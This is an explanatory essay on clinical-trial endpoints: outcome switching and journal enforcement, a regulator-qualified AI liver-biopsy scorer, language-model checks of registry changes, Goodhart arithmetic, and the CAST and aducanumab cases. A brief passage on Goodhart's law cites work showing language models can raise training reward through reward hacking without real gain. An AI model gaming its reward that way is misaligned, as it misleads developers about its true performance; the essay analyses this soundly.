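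It's still unclear why the early results were so good. Nakahara and colleagues found that the trials' results on activity disagreed substantially, and that the disagreement disappeared when they excluded REBUILD. A smaller share of REBUILD's patients had high blood pressure in the lungs, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Nathan and colleagues separately analyzed the patients who probably had it and found no benefit in them either. The remaining possible explanations are luck in two small cohorts, flexible analysis, or some other difference between the patients, such as age. The walking test and the patients' questionnaires showed no benefit either, so REBUILD's failure doesn't show that activity was a bad proxy.

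Readers couldn't have ruled out flexible analysis from the registry entry alone. MedPath's copy of the entry, *A Study to Assess Pulsed Inhaled Nitric Oxide*, gives the primary outcome as the change in moderate-to-vigorous activity "as Measured by Actigraphy" from baseline to month four. All 576 calculations fit that wording, though the analysis plan may well have narrowed them to one.

DiMe's *Enhancing clinical insights* (2025), a case study about the sensor's vendor, ActiGraph, still cites the early success. It describes how walking distance and oxygen saturation missed significance, how activity reached it, and how the switch "saved the clinical development program". The case study appeared almost two years after REBUILD failed and doesn't mention the failure.

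### A liver score that regulators have qualified

The FDA's agreement on activity covered one company's programme. Regulators can also qualify a measurement tool, which lets any company use it for a stated purpose. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) did this on 27 February 2025 for AIM-NASH, an AI tool that reads liver biopsies, and the FDA followed on 8 December 2025. (Its developer, PathAI (2025), now calls it AIM-MASH AI Assist.)

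The tool is for trials in MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Pathologists score a biopsy for fat (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3), swollen cells (0 to 2) and scarring (0 to 4). They often disagree, especially about inflammation and swollen cells, and a pathologist may score the same slide differently the second time. According to the EMA, PathAI trained its model on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, who assessed over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials.

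EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes how PathAI set acceptance criteria in advance, checked its models against them on an internal test set and then on a held-out one, and locked the software before validating it. The reference in most validation studies was a panel of two pathologists, with a third to settle disagreements. PathAI compared how closely the tool's scores and individual pathologists' scores matched the panel's, using margins it had also fixed beforehand. In the final study, which tested the tool as trials would use it, the tool was no worse than individual pathologists on fat and scarring, and better on inflammation and swollen cells. The FDA (2025) describes the evidence more cautiously, as showing that pathologists using the tool agreed with the expert consensus about as well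 as individual pathologists did.

The lock also covers how the model is used. The EMA's approval applies to its use with slides from one type of scanner, the Aperio AT2, and with one central pathologist who reviews each slide and accepts or rejects the score. Pathologists also remain fully responsible for the final reading under the FDA's terms.

The EMA has also set out what happens if the software changes. A company that used the tool in its phase 2 or phase 3 trials must document any further development, even minor changes, when it applies to sell its drug. A major change, such as a substantial amount of new training data, calls for new validation and may require PathAI to have the tool qualified again. The EMA has no simpler procedure for updating a qualification, which gives PathAI a reason to leave known faults alone. The EMA says it encourages improvements, but the paperwork pulls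 the other way. (Rules that approve certain updates to medical AI in advance try to ease this problem.)

All of this makes the score reproducible, which is valuable when pathologists disagree as much as they do here. But the tool learned from pathologists, and PathAI tested it against pathologists, so a mistake common to the profession could pass every check, and locking the model would then preserve it. When several people read slides independently, some of their errors cancel out across a few hundred biopsies, whereas a locked model makes the same error on every slide that triggers it.

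An error that occurs equally often in both groups does limited harm, because it largely cancels out when the groups are compared. An error that the treatment itself triggers is more dangerous. Suppose the lung drug that makes patients restless adds 50 minutes of fidgeting a day, and the sensor's software classes three in ten of those minutes as active. The drug will appear to add 15 active minutes a day, and rerunning the locked code on the same recordings will give the same result.

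## Rules against outcome switching and how well they hold

Outcome switching means reporting outcomes other than the prespecified ones, or changing their rank or timing, without saying so. A company can do this even after registering its endpoint and locking its software. Switching brings back the selection that prespecification should prevent. It can also mislead readers more than having no plan at all, because a registry entry gives them a reason to trust the paper.

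When Chen and colleagues compared registry entries with published papers, they sorted the 130 trials that had changed a primary outcome by the type of change. The lung-drug trial could have made any of these changes:

| Form | In the lung-drug trial | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Average active minutes, the registered primary outcome, don't appear in the paper as an outcome of any declared rank | 66 |
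| Addition | The longest unbroken spell of activity, which the company never registered, appears as the primary outcome | 40 |
| Changed time point | The paper gives active minutes at week eight instead of week sixteen | 17 |
| Demotion | Active minutes become a secondary outcome | 6 |
| Promotion | The walking test, registered as secondary, becomes primary | 1 |

One trial can combine several of these. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a review of 89 audits, gives the example of a trial of an ultrasound treatment for tremor. The investigators registered the severity of complications as their primary outcome and a tremor score over about twelve months as a secondary one. In the paper, the primary outcome was the change in hand tremor after three months. The new outcome may well matter more to patients, so the change isn't damning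 in itself. To judge it, a reader needs to know when and why the investigators made it.

### What authors may change

Medicine's main rule on outcome switching comes from CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist for papers that report randomised trials. CONSORT permits changes as long as authors declare them. The 2010 version required authors to report "any changes to trial outcomes after the trial commenced, with reasons". The current version, in *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), requires them to report "important changes to the trial after it commenced", including any outcomes or analyses that they hadn't prespecified, again with reasons.

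The new wording also covers analyses, but the word "important" gives authors some discretion. An author might decide that dropping a secondary outcome was unimportant. Other checklist items limit this discretion by requiring authors to list their prespecified primary and secondary outcomes, with the measurement and time point for each, and to give a result for every one.

The rule's wording doesn't mention dates. According to the EQUATOR Network's guide to this item, *10. Changes to trial protocol*, authors should also report when they made each change, because changes before and after unblinding can carry different risks of bias. The guide cites a heart trial as an example of good practice. The trial's primary endpoint was death from any cause. During a masked analysis, its monitoring board noticed that fewer patients were dying than expected, so the trial would be too small to detect a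 benefit. The steering committee then added a second primary endpoint, death or admission to hospital for heart disease, which had been the leading secondary endpoint. This is a promotion, but the authors explained it in the paper, so readers can judge it.

Many journals endorse CONSORT, and some evidence suggests that this improves reporting. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of more than 16,000 trials, in which papers in endorsing journals reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely than papers elsewhere. But this may be because endorsing journals attract more careful authors.

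### Five journals and 58 letters

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested how well the rule holds at journals that endorse it. They checked every trial published over six weeks in late 2015 in five leading medical journals on CONSORT's list of endorsers: the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*), *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, *The BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. For each trial, they compared the outcomes in the paper with those in a protocol or registry entry from before the trial began.

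Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction. On average, authors correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary outcomes, and added 5.4 outcomes per trial without declaring them as new. The share of primary outcomes reported correctly ranged from 25% to 96% across journals.

The team wrote a letter to the journal about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days. At least one journal published every letter it received, and at least one published none.

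*COMPare* quotes several reasons that editors gave for objecting, along with the team's answers. Editors at *Annals* wrote that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor, and that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". The team replied that CONSORT already lets authors switch to a better outcome if they declare the change. In *Annals* papers, authors had declared only 6% of the outcomes they added.

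*Annals* editors also objected that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that the protocol is a better guide to what investigators planned. This objection is stronger, because only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began, so the team had to rely on the registry for most of them. The team answered that it used registry entries only as a last resort, and that authors should disclose any conflict between the entry and the protocol. For one trial, it found three different sets of prespecified outcomes in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period. Some of the discrepancies are probably clerical, but a reader who finds three versions of a plan still can't tell which one the investigators followed.

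*NEJM* told Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues that it had no space to print every secondary outcome. They pointed out that the journal's authors had found space for new ones, and published the whole correspondence along with their results for 23 *NEJM* trials. Trial authors had correctly reported 31 of 32 primary outcomes, so the journal did very well on the outcomes that matter most. But they had left out or misreported 160 secondary outcomes and added 65 new outcomes, declaring two of them as additions.

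The team sent *NEJM* 20 letters, and the journal published none. One editor wrote that the journal had never "required authors to comply with CONSORT". In four later replies, identical except for the greeting, three different editors said they had found no clinically meaningful discrepancy that required a correction.

The editor also argued that any interested reader could compare the paper with the protocol and the registry. The team had been making that comparison, and it took between one and seven hours per trial. Few doctors will spend that long checking a paper before they prescribe a drug, and most presumably assume that the journal has already checked it.

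These counts don't measure how often switching misled anyone. The team accepted that some misreporting would leave a trial's conclusion unchanged, but argued that tolerating harmless switches makes it easier for investigators to get away with switches meant to make a treatment look better. This argument about incentives seems right, but it doesn't establish how much harm switching does.

### Changes that only the archive shows

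*COMPare* used plans from before each trial began. A hurried editor is more likely to check the current registry entry, which investigators can update at any time. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) examined the changes to primary outcomes that such an editor would miss.

Researchers collected the registry histories of 1,746 randomised trials that German university medical centres completed between 2009 and 2017. For each trial, they compared the registry entries at the trial's start, at its completion, at publication and at the time of their own study. They then read the papers from a random sample of 292 trials. They classed a change as major if investigators added or dropped a primary outcome, or switched an outcome between primary and secondary. Minor changes included new time points and extra detail,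 such as specifying that family members would record a patient's seizures.

In 161 of the 292 trials (55%), investigators changed a primary outcome after the start, and in 67 (23%) they made a major change. In 41 trials (14%), the paper fully matched the latest registry entry, but only because investigators had changed the entry earlier. An editor could have caught these changes only by checking the old versions. In 131 of the full set of 1,746 trials, investigators changed a primary outcome in the registry after publication.

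Only two of the 161 trials had papers that mentioned the changes in outcomes. One paper described the new outcome as a more sensitive and direct measure, and the other stated that some of the primary outcomes would be reported elsewhere.

The 55% depends on a broad definition of change. Some of the minor changes made an outcome more precise, which is an improvement if it happens early enough. But Chen and colleagues counted a new time point as a major change, so the 23% would be higher by their standard. Deciding whether a paper matches its registry entry also takes judgement. Two reviewers often disagreed at first, partly because 48 of the papers never clearly identified a primary outcome.

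Differing definitions probably also explain much of the variation between audits. The 2023 review pooled 70 audits of primary outcomes and estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies had a discrepancy. But results varied so much that the next audit could plausibly find anything from 10% to 68%.

A recent audit found an even higher rate of changes. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) compared the earliest and latest registry entries for 54 trials, all of which finished after a 2017 US rule tightened registration requirements. In 51 of the trials, at least one outcome changed substantively, and 26 had a change that could alter how readers interpret the primary outcome.

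The timing of the changes is the most worrying result. In 31 of the 51 trials with changes, investigators recorded most of them after collecting the last primary-outcome data, and in another 19 they did so after publication. Only one trial's changes date from the enrolment period. In 46 trials (90%), investigators did not acknowledge the changes in either the registry or the paper.

Some of this has a fairly innocent explanation. The most common change, in 33 of the 54 trials, was to make a definition clearer or more specific. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* found that 13% of registered outcomes had complete definitions before trials began, compared with about 75% in the latest entries, which also contained results. Investigators may have filled in the gaps when they posted their results. The registry shows only when they recorded a change, which they may have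 decided on much earlier in an analysis plan.

But adding detail after the results are in can do harm. If the lung-drug company had registered only "physical activity, 16 weeks", a later clarification would have looked like an improvement to the registry entry, but it would also have let the company choose among the twelve endpoints that fit the original wording.

Industry-funded trials are not clearly the worst offenders in these audits. Forbes and colleagues found that they were less likely to have a high-impact change to a primary outcome. Holst and colleagues found that industry-sponsored trials changed their registry entries more often (47% against 14%), but suggested that this could reflect more diligent updating. Companies have staff to manage amendments, and regulators may inspect their records, while a university researcher running a small sleep trial often has no such staff or inspections.

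### Whether switched trials report larger effects

If investigators changed outcomes for reasons unrelated to the results, the changes would make trials harder to interpret but wouldn't systematically favour the treatment. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing the effects reported in trials with and without a changed primary outcome. They could convert the results of 338 of their 389 trials to odds ratios, which compare the odds of a bad outcome with and without the treatment. A ratio below 1 favours the treatment.

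On average, the odds ratio in trials with a change was 0.84 times that in trials without one (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96), which is the source of the headline figure that reported effects were 16% larger. A treatment with an odds ratio of 0.80 in a trial without a change would have an odds ratio of about 0.67 in a trial with one. Adjusting for features such as funding and trial design made little difference.

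The estimate is sensitive to which trials are included. When Chen and colleagues left out the 74 trials that compared more than two groups, the ratio rose to 0.96, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.11, so there was no longer a clear difference. Trials with several groups offer more comparisons to choose from, so switching may distort their results more. The pattern could also be due to chance in a few dozen trials. In either case, it would be wrong to assume that any given switched trial overstates its effect by 16%.

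*Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2009 audit in which 19 of the 23 outcome discrepancies that could be assessed favoured a statistically significant result. In another set of trials, 54 of 82 did. This is what one would expect if investigators chose outcomes partly based on their results, though many discrepancies had too little information to judge whether they favoured significance.

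Investigators can also gain a lot by choosing how to define an outcome. Prieto and colleagues cite a case study that reanalysed a single trial using eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratios ranged from 0.23, a very large benefit (p < 0.001), to 0.94, almost no effect (p = 0.89). The case study did not show that the original investigators had picked a favourable definition.

### Large heart trials before and after 2000

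*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later.

None of the earlier trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and all of the later ones were. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that registration may have stopped investigators from picking their best result and calling it primary. Their best evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome afterward, about half of the later trials could have claimed success, close to the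 57% before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations:

- **Tougher comparisons.** New drugs might have had to compete with effective treatments instead of placebos. But 60% of the earlier trials used a placebo, as did 64% of the later ones.
- **Less industry involvement.** Companies might push for positive results, but 23 of the 25 later trials had industry money or free medicines.
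- **Publication bias.** If investigators had once buried their failures, the earlier record would look too good. Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials partly because nearly all of them get published.
- **More precise trials.** Better management should make real benefits easier to detect, so it would have raised the success rate.
- **Weaker treatments.** Researchers might have run out of effective drugs. Kaplan and Irvin thought this unlikely because the treatments already had regulatory approval and earlier studies behind them.
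- **Better routine care.** As ordinary treatment of heart disease improves, a new drug has less left to add. Kaplan and Irvin accepted that this could explain some of the decline.

The answer about weaker treatments isn't very convincing. The later trials included tests of vitamin E, fish-oil fatty acids, an antibiotic and hormone therapy. Approval of an antibiotic for infections is weak evidence that it prevents heart attacks.

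The kind of outcome also changed. Many of the earlier trials used surrogates such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are often easier to improve than survival. Sorting the trials by their listed primary outcomes gives roughly this picture of how many found a benefit:

| Primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical events, such as deaths and strokes | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
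| Surrogates, such as blood pressure | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |
| All | 17 of 30 | 2 of 25 |

A shift away from surrogates therefore can't explain the decline, because the success rate also collapsed among trials that counted clinical events.

A more serious problem is that most of the 25 later trials weren't prospectively registered in the sense that journal editors now use. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it was in ClinicalTrials.gov before its results came out. The registry opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 trials had started before then, judging by when they first received funding, so their entries can't have fixed the outcomes before the trials began. The entries could still have discouraged investigators from switching outcomes between registration and publication, and the original protocols may have named the same outcomes.

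Even with perfect registration dates, a before-and-after comparison couldn't isolate the effect of registration. Every earlier trial was unregistered and every later one was registered, so registration coincides with everything else that changed around 2000, including stricter reporting standards and closer involvement by the NHLBI in running its trials. Statistical adjustment can't separate causes that always change together. That would take registered and unregistered trials of similar treatments from the same years. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that they can't show registration caused the decline. It probably contributed, since many of the later trials had a favourable secondary result that could have been offered instead, but the drop from 57% to 8% doesn't measure its effect.

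### Checking by machine

Checking a trial by hand takes hours, which is one reason journals rarely do it. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* tests whether language models can do the checking. The method compares the last registry entry from before a trial began with the latest one. Three OpenAI models extract the parts of each outcome's definition, match outcomes across the two entries and classify any differences. The final answer is the one that at least two models give.

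The researchers tested the method on 150 trials with 2,292 outcomes, using two human raters as the standard. The method caught 96% of the outcomes that had disappeared from the later entry, 98% of those that investigators had added, and all of those that had moved between primary and secondary. Among outcomes that appeared in both entries, it caught 97% of those that had changed, and 95% of the changes it flagged were real. It cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial, depending on the model, and one model took about a minute and a half.

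The precision figure makes the method look better than it is, because 84% of the outcomes in both entries had changed, and a program that flagged all of them would have had a precision of 0.84. The published figures imply that the method wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the unchanged outcomes. If only 30% of outcomes had changed, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.6. The human raters also saw a model's answers while making their own judgements, which may have increased agreement. Still, a few false alarms are tolerable at this price, and newer models would probably do better than those tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

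The method compares registry entries only with each other. But outcome switching happens in papers, where the definition of an outcome may be spread over the methods, a table and a footnote. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, studied part of this problem by asking small open models whether a reported outcome matched a stated primary one. Answering can require medical knowledge, such as knowing that "glycaemic control" is an acceptable match for a particular blood-sugar measurement but that "systolic BP" covers only part of "blood pressure". The best combination of models was right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for always answering "different", since most pairs didn't match. About one in ten of the models' written explanations contained invented material.

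Better models should fix most of these errors, but even with accurate reading, the registry method can't show whether a change was important or scientifically justified, and it doesn't account for whether the investigators had seen results when they made it. It would flag the blinded change of endpoint in the remdesivir trial ACTT-1 in the same way as a change a company made the day after unblinding. Telling them apart requires dated records of who knew what, and many of those records aren't public.

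Someone also has to act on the discrepancies that checks find. In an experiment mentioned in the 2023 review, sending registry details to the peer reviewers of submitted papers didn't reduce discrepancies. *NEJM*'s editors had lists of specific discrepancies when they rejected all 20 letters.

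## What a fixed endpoint cannot prevent

Suppose every journal enforced its rules and every company reported exactly the outcomes it had registered. Readers could then trust that nobody had picked the measure for its result, but they still wouldn't know whether a better score meant healthier patients. Some simple arithmetic separates the two worries. It treats each score as a sum:

proxy = true value + error

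### Ten measures of one drug, one measure of a hundred drugs

If a company measures a useless drug's effect in ten ways and reports only the highest result, selection alone inflates the reported effect. The true effect is zero, so each measure contains only error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest of ten averages about 1.5. The highest of twenty averages about 1.9, just short of the 1.96 at which a single test reaches a p-value of 0.05. Overlap between the measures reduces this inflation. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the highest of ten averages about 1.1.

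If the company instead names one of the ten measures before the trial, the error in that measure averages zero. The drug may still look better than it is by chance, at the rate readers already allow for, but the bias is gone, even if the company names a poor measure.

Under optimization, the company has a single measure and 100 candidate drugs, and it develops whichever drug scores highest. Each score is the sum of the drug's true value and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, so the winning drug scores about 2.5 × 1.41 = 3.5 on average. Value and error vary equally, so on average the drug's true value accounts for only half of that score, or about 1.8.

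This calculation doesn't depend on when the company chose its measure. If the company had registered the measure ten years earlier and locked the software, the winner would still score 3.5 and be worth 1.8. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this kind of disappointment, which doesn't require a biased measure. In the paper's illustration, which the reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, the best of three worthless options looks 0.85 standard deviations better than it is, although each estimate is right on average.

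A company that knew both variances could halve the winner's score. But it would need a trusted measurement of the true value to learn the variance of the error, and if it had one for every candidate, it wouldn't need the proxy.

In a repeat trial, the winning drug's score would fall to about 1.8 if its error was due to chance, but would stay at 3.5 if the drug itself causes the error, as with fidgeting.

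The company can also check the winner with a second measure that it didn't use for choosing. Give this measure the same structure, true value plus an error of variance 1. What it reads depends on how its error relates to the error in the proxy:

| Quantity | Average for the winning drug |
|---|---|
| Proxy used to choose it | 3.5 |
| True value | 1.8 |
| Second measure, independent errors | 1.8 |
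| Second measure, errors correlated at 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Second measure, identical errors | 3.5 |
| Best of ten second measures with independent errors, picked afterwards | 3.3 |

If the errors are independent, the second measure is right on average, because the choice did not favour drugs with a high error on it. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, a drug with 1.8 units of error on the proxy has an average error of 0.9 on the second measure. The second measure then averages 1.8 + 0.9 = 2.7, so half of the exaggeration remains. In the trial of the drug that makes patients restless, an ankle sensor's errors would be correlated with the proxy's, whereas a breathlessness questionnaire's errors would probably be quite different.

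In the bottom row of the table, the company selects among checks. If it tries ten unbiased checks and reports the best one, it gets 3.3, which seems to strongly confirm the 3.5. So the check must be chosen in advance as well as have independent errors. The company also can't use it to choose the drug. If it had ranked the 100 drugs by the average of both measures, it would have found a somewhat better drug, worth about 2.0, but both measures would have put its value at about 3.1.

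### When very large errors are possible

These numbers are fairly reassuring. The winner is much better than an average candidate, and even a perfect measure would have found a drug worth only 2.5. A larger search also finds a better drug, although the winner's score exaggerates its value by more. With 10,000 candidates, the winner scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7.

That reassurance depends on errors following a bell curve, under which very large errors almost never happen. Suppose instead that one drug in a hundred makes patients restless, which adds 10 to its score and nothing to its value. Among 100 candidates, there is a 63% chance of at least one such drug, and if there is one, it will almost certainly win. Averaged over many such searches, the winner now scores about 7.9, more than twice as much as before, and has a value of about 0.8, less than half what it was.

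Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme values become rare only slowly. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why this matters when selecting for high scores. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, a very high score most likely comes from a fairly good drug with a fairly large error, because an extreme amount of either is disproportionately rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the score more likely comes from one enormous error. When the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, stricter selection raises the winner's expected true value at first, but that value eventually falls back to that of a candidate picked at random. If the tails of the errors are thin enough, it keeps rising.

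*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the argument to language models. Developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point, hoping to limit reward hacking. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, the training reward can still rise with no gain in true value.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to a real proxy, since nobody observes the tail of an error distribution until a case falls in it. The essay also assumes that errors are independent of true value, which it concedes is doubtful. A commenter objects that a proxy usually fails because it stops tracking the goal in unfamiliar conditions, which doesn't look much like random noise. For example, smiling faces are a good sign of happy people, but they would stop being one if someone filled the world with smiling dolls.

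If a proxy's error is independent of the true value, strict selection never leaves the chooser worse off, on average, than picking at random, but it can if the two are dependent. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) constructs a case in which the error averages zero at every level of true value but has a longer tail at some levels than at others, and selecting harder on the proxy drives the expected true value down without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that dependence changes little if both value and error have light tails, so the harm seems to come from dependence combined with heavy tails.

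### Heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

In the 1980s, cardiologists worried about extra heartbeats after a heart attack because patients who had many of them were about four times as likely to die. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats very well, so many doctors believed the drugs saved lives. DeMets and Friedman's *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* describes the trial, known as CAST, that tested this belief.

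The investigators had chosen the drugs by the proxy in two rounds. The first was a pilot study of 502 patients, which the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010) summarises. The pilot's main test of a drug was whether it cut a patient's extra beats by at least 70%. Flecainide did so in 83% of patients, encainide in 70%, moricizine in 66% and imipramine in 52%. Extra beats come and go on their own, so 37% of patients on placebo also met this threshold. The investigators dropped imipramine and took the other three into CAST.

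The second round took place inside CAST. Each patient tried one or more of the three drugs, and went on to the main trial only if one of them suppressed at least 80% of the extra beats. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of 2,309 patients qualified. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to the drug that had worked for them or to a matching placebo. So one of the drugs had already improved the proxy in every patient in the comparison.

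The prespecified primary endpoint was death from arrhythmia, with death from any cause as a secondary endpoint. The investigators had planned a one-sided test, for benefit only. Three months before the first patient enrolled, the trial's independent safety board asked for a stricter threshold for benefit and added a matching advisory boundary for harm. DeMets and Friedman recall that the board didn't expect to need the harm boundary.

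In April 1989, after only about 15% of the expected events, the results crossed that boundary and the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. These are the final figures, after an average of ten months:

| Death or cardiac arrest | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| From arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| From other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Not from heart causes | 3 | 5 |
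| All | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The totals include eight resuscitated patients, seven of them on the drugs. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 people were taking encainide or flecainide when the news came out.

An earlier and much smaller trial suggests what would have happened if CAST's primary endpoint had been the proxy. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that the trial's investigators gave 48 patients the antiarrhythmic drug lorcainide and 47 a placebo, with severe arrhythmias as the primary outcome. Among the patients they could still assess at week six, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. They concluded that the drug was effective, although by then nine patients on lorcainide had died, compared with one on placebo. The investigators correctly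 noted that they hadn't designed the study to evaluate survival.

CAST's result is worse than the arithmetic with 100 candidates suggests, since the drugs that did best on the proxy were worse than no drug. Perhaps most drugs of this type harm such patients, regardless of how a doctor chooses among them. Or the property that suppresses harmless extra beats may also provoke fatal ones, in which case value and error weren't independent. Maloney wrote that the data did not clearly establish the cause.

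Even a death endpoint can miss deaths, depending on when the investigators start counting. In the trial's opening phase, when patients tried out the drugs, nobody received a placebo, so the investigators could not tell whether the drugs killed people in the first days of treatment. When they continued the trial with moricizine as the only remaining drug, they included a placebo group from the start. In the first two weeks, 17 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo died suddenly, and the board recommended stopping moricizine as well.

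### An Alzheimer's drug approved on a brain scan

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 its maker, Biogen, began two trials of identical design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,640 patients in each. The primary endpoint was the clinical change by week 78 on the CDR-SB, an 18-point scale of thinking and everyday functioning.

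In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials, because a planned interim analysis predicted that they would fail. That analysis had pooled the two trials on the assumption that their results would be similar, and they weren't. Once Biogen had the rest of the data collected before the announcement, it ran the prespecified analysis on each trial. Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, give these differences between the high dose and placebo:

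| Measure at week 78 | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening on the CDR-SB (primary endpoint) | 0.39 points less (p = 0.012) | 0.03 points more (p = 0.833) |
| Amyloid signal on brain scans | 0.278 lower | 0.232 lower |
| p-tau in blood, another marker of the disease | 0.667 lower | 0.777 lower |

In November 2020 the FDA put the clinical results to its committee of outside advisers. Ten of the eleven voted against the drug and one abstained, according to the University of Washington's *Aducanumab Case Study* (2022). On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved it anyway through a different route, accelerated approval, with amyloid as the surrogate endpoint. Accelerated approval lets the agency accept a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, on condition that the company runs another trial to verify that benefit.

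In *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease*, FDA officials Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni (2021) explained the agency's reasons for approving the drug. They agreed with the advisers that the clinical data were not convincing on their own. But the drug had clearly reduced amyloid in every trial, and across several antibodies a larger reduction went with slower decline. They argued that earlier amyloid drugs had failed because they removed little or no plaque. Patients were losing abilities they would never regain, and many had told the agency they would accept some uncertainty in exchange for earlier access.

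The critics included seven of the advisers. In *Revisiting FDA Approval of Aducanumab*, Alexander, Knopman and colleagues doubted that amyloid was a suitable surrogate at all. According to Endpoints News' *Alzheimer's adcomm members question FDA*, they pointed out that more than two dozen treatments based on the amyloid theory had gone through late-stage trials without showing a meaningful benefit. They could also object to the procedure, since the committee had never discussed accelerated approval, as Cavazzoni acknowledged in *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease*. An inspector general later found that the FDA considered a surrogate "when it appeared that the drug could not achieve traditional FDA approval", as quoted by the health-care news outlet AJMC (2025). The FDA had already responded to part of this criticism in a letter to the advisers, where it noted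 that the accelerated route had come up earlier in the drug's development.

Prespecification helped a good deal here, because Biogen reported the primary endpoint for both trials and anyone could see that ENGAGE had failed. But a regulator doesn't have to base its decision on the endpoint a company committed to. Changing the basis for approval after the clinical results were in was a form of selection, although the amyloid result itself wasn't a chance finding. Amyloid fell in both trials and would surely fall in a third, but it was still unclear how much that reduction would help patients.

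ENGAGE is the most direct evidence on that point. Amyloid fell about five-sixths as much in ENGAGE as in EMERGE. If the clinical benefit were proportional to the fall in amyloid, ENGAGE's patients should have gained about 0.33 points, but the trial's 95% confidence interval excludes any benefit above 0.26. Biogen attributes the gap to having raised the dose for some patients partway through, which affected more people in EMERGE. That's plausible, but Biogen arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. A small true benefit of perhaps 0.2 points would also fit both trials.

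The blood test may not provide independent support. P-tau fell in both trials, but it fell slightly more in ENGAGE, where patients as a group gained nothing, and patients whose amyloid dropped further also tended to have larger drops in p-tau. If removing plaque lowers p-tau whether or not it preserves memory, the two markers share an error, and the blood test resembles the second measure that reads 2.7 when the truth is 1.8.

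Later amyloid drugs gave the FDA some support. Pink Sheet's *The Conflicting Lessons Of Aduhelm* calls the agency's sense of vindication understandable, but adds that critics of the approval are not arguing about the science. Lecanemab, one of the later drugs, avoided the procedural complaint because it was considered for accelerated approval from the beginning, as Alzforum's *Lecanemab Follows Aduhelm's Path to Accelerated Approval* explains. Evidence that another antibody helps patients wouldn't settle whether aducanumab does. Biogen dropped aducanumab in January 2024, saying it was redirecting resources, and denied any concern about safety or efficacy.

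### Whether a public target invites gaming

One possible argument against fixing endpoints in public is that companies will find ways to raise a number if they know years ahead that their treatments will be judged by it. Some of those ways won't help patients.

The objection is often right about sponsors, though mostly about what they do before and between trials. A company can screen compounds for their effect on an accepted surrogate, then choose the dose and the kind of patient that show the largest effect. Healio's *Aduhelm one of FDA's most controversial approvals in agency history, experts argue* (2021) reports that two researchers, Alexander and Karlawish, feared the FDA's acceptance of amyloid would prompt companies to seek approval for other drugs that lower it without clearly helping anyone. The history of the heart drugs may be another example. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness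 of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts Holman's argument that it was a case of massive bias by commercial sponsors, not just an honest mistake about how the heart works.

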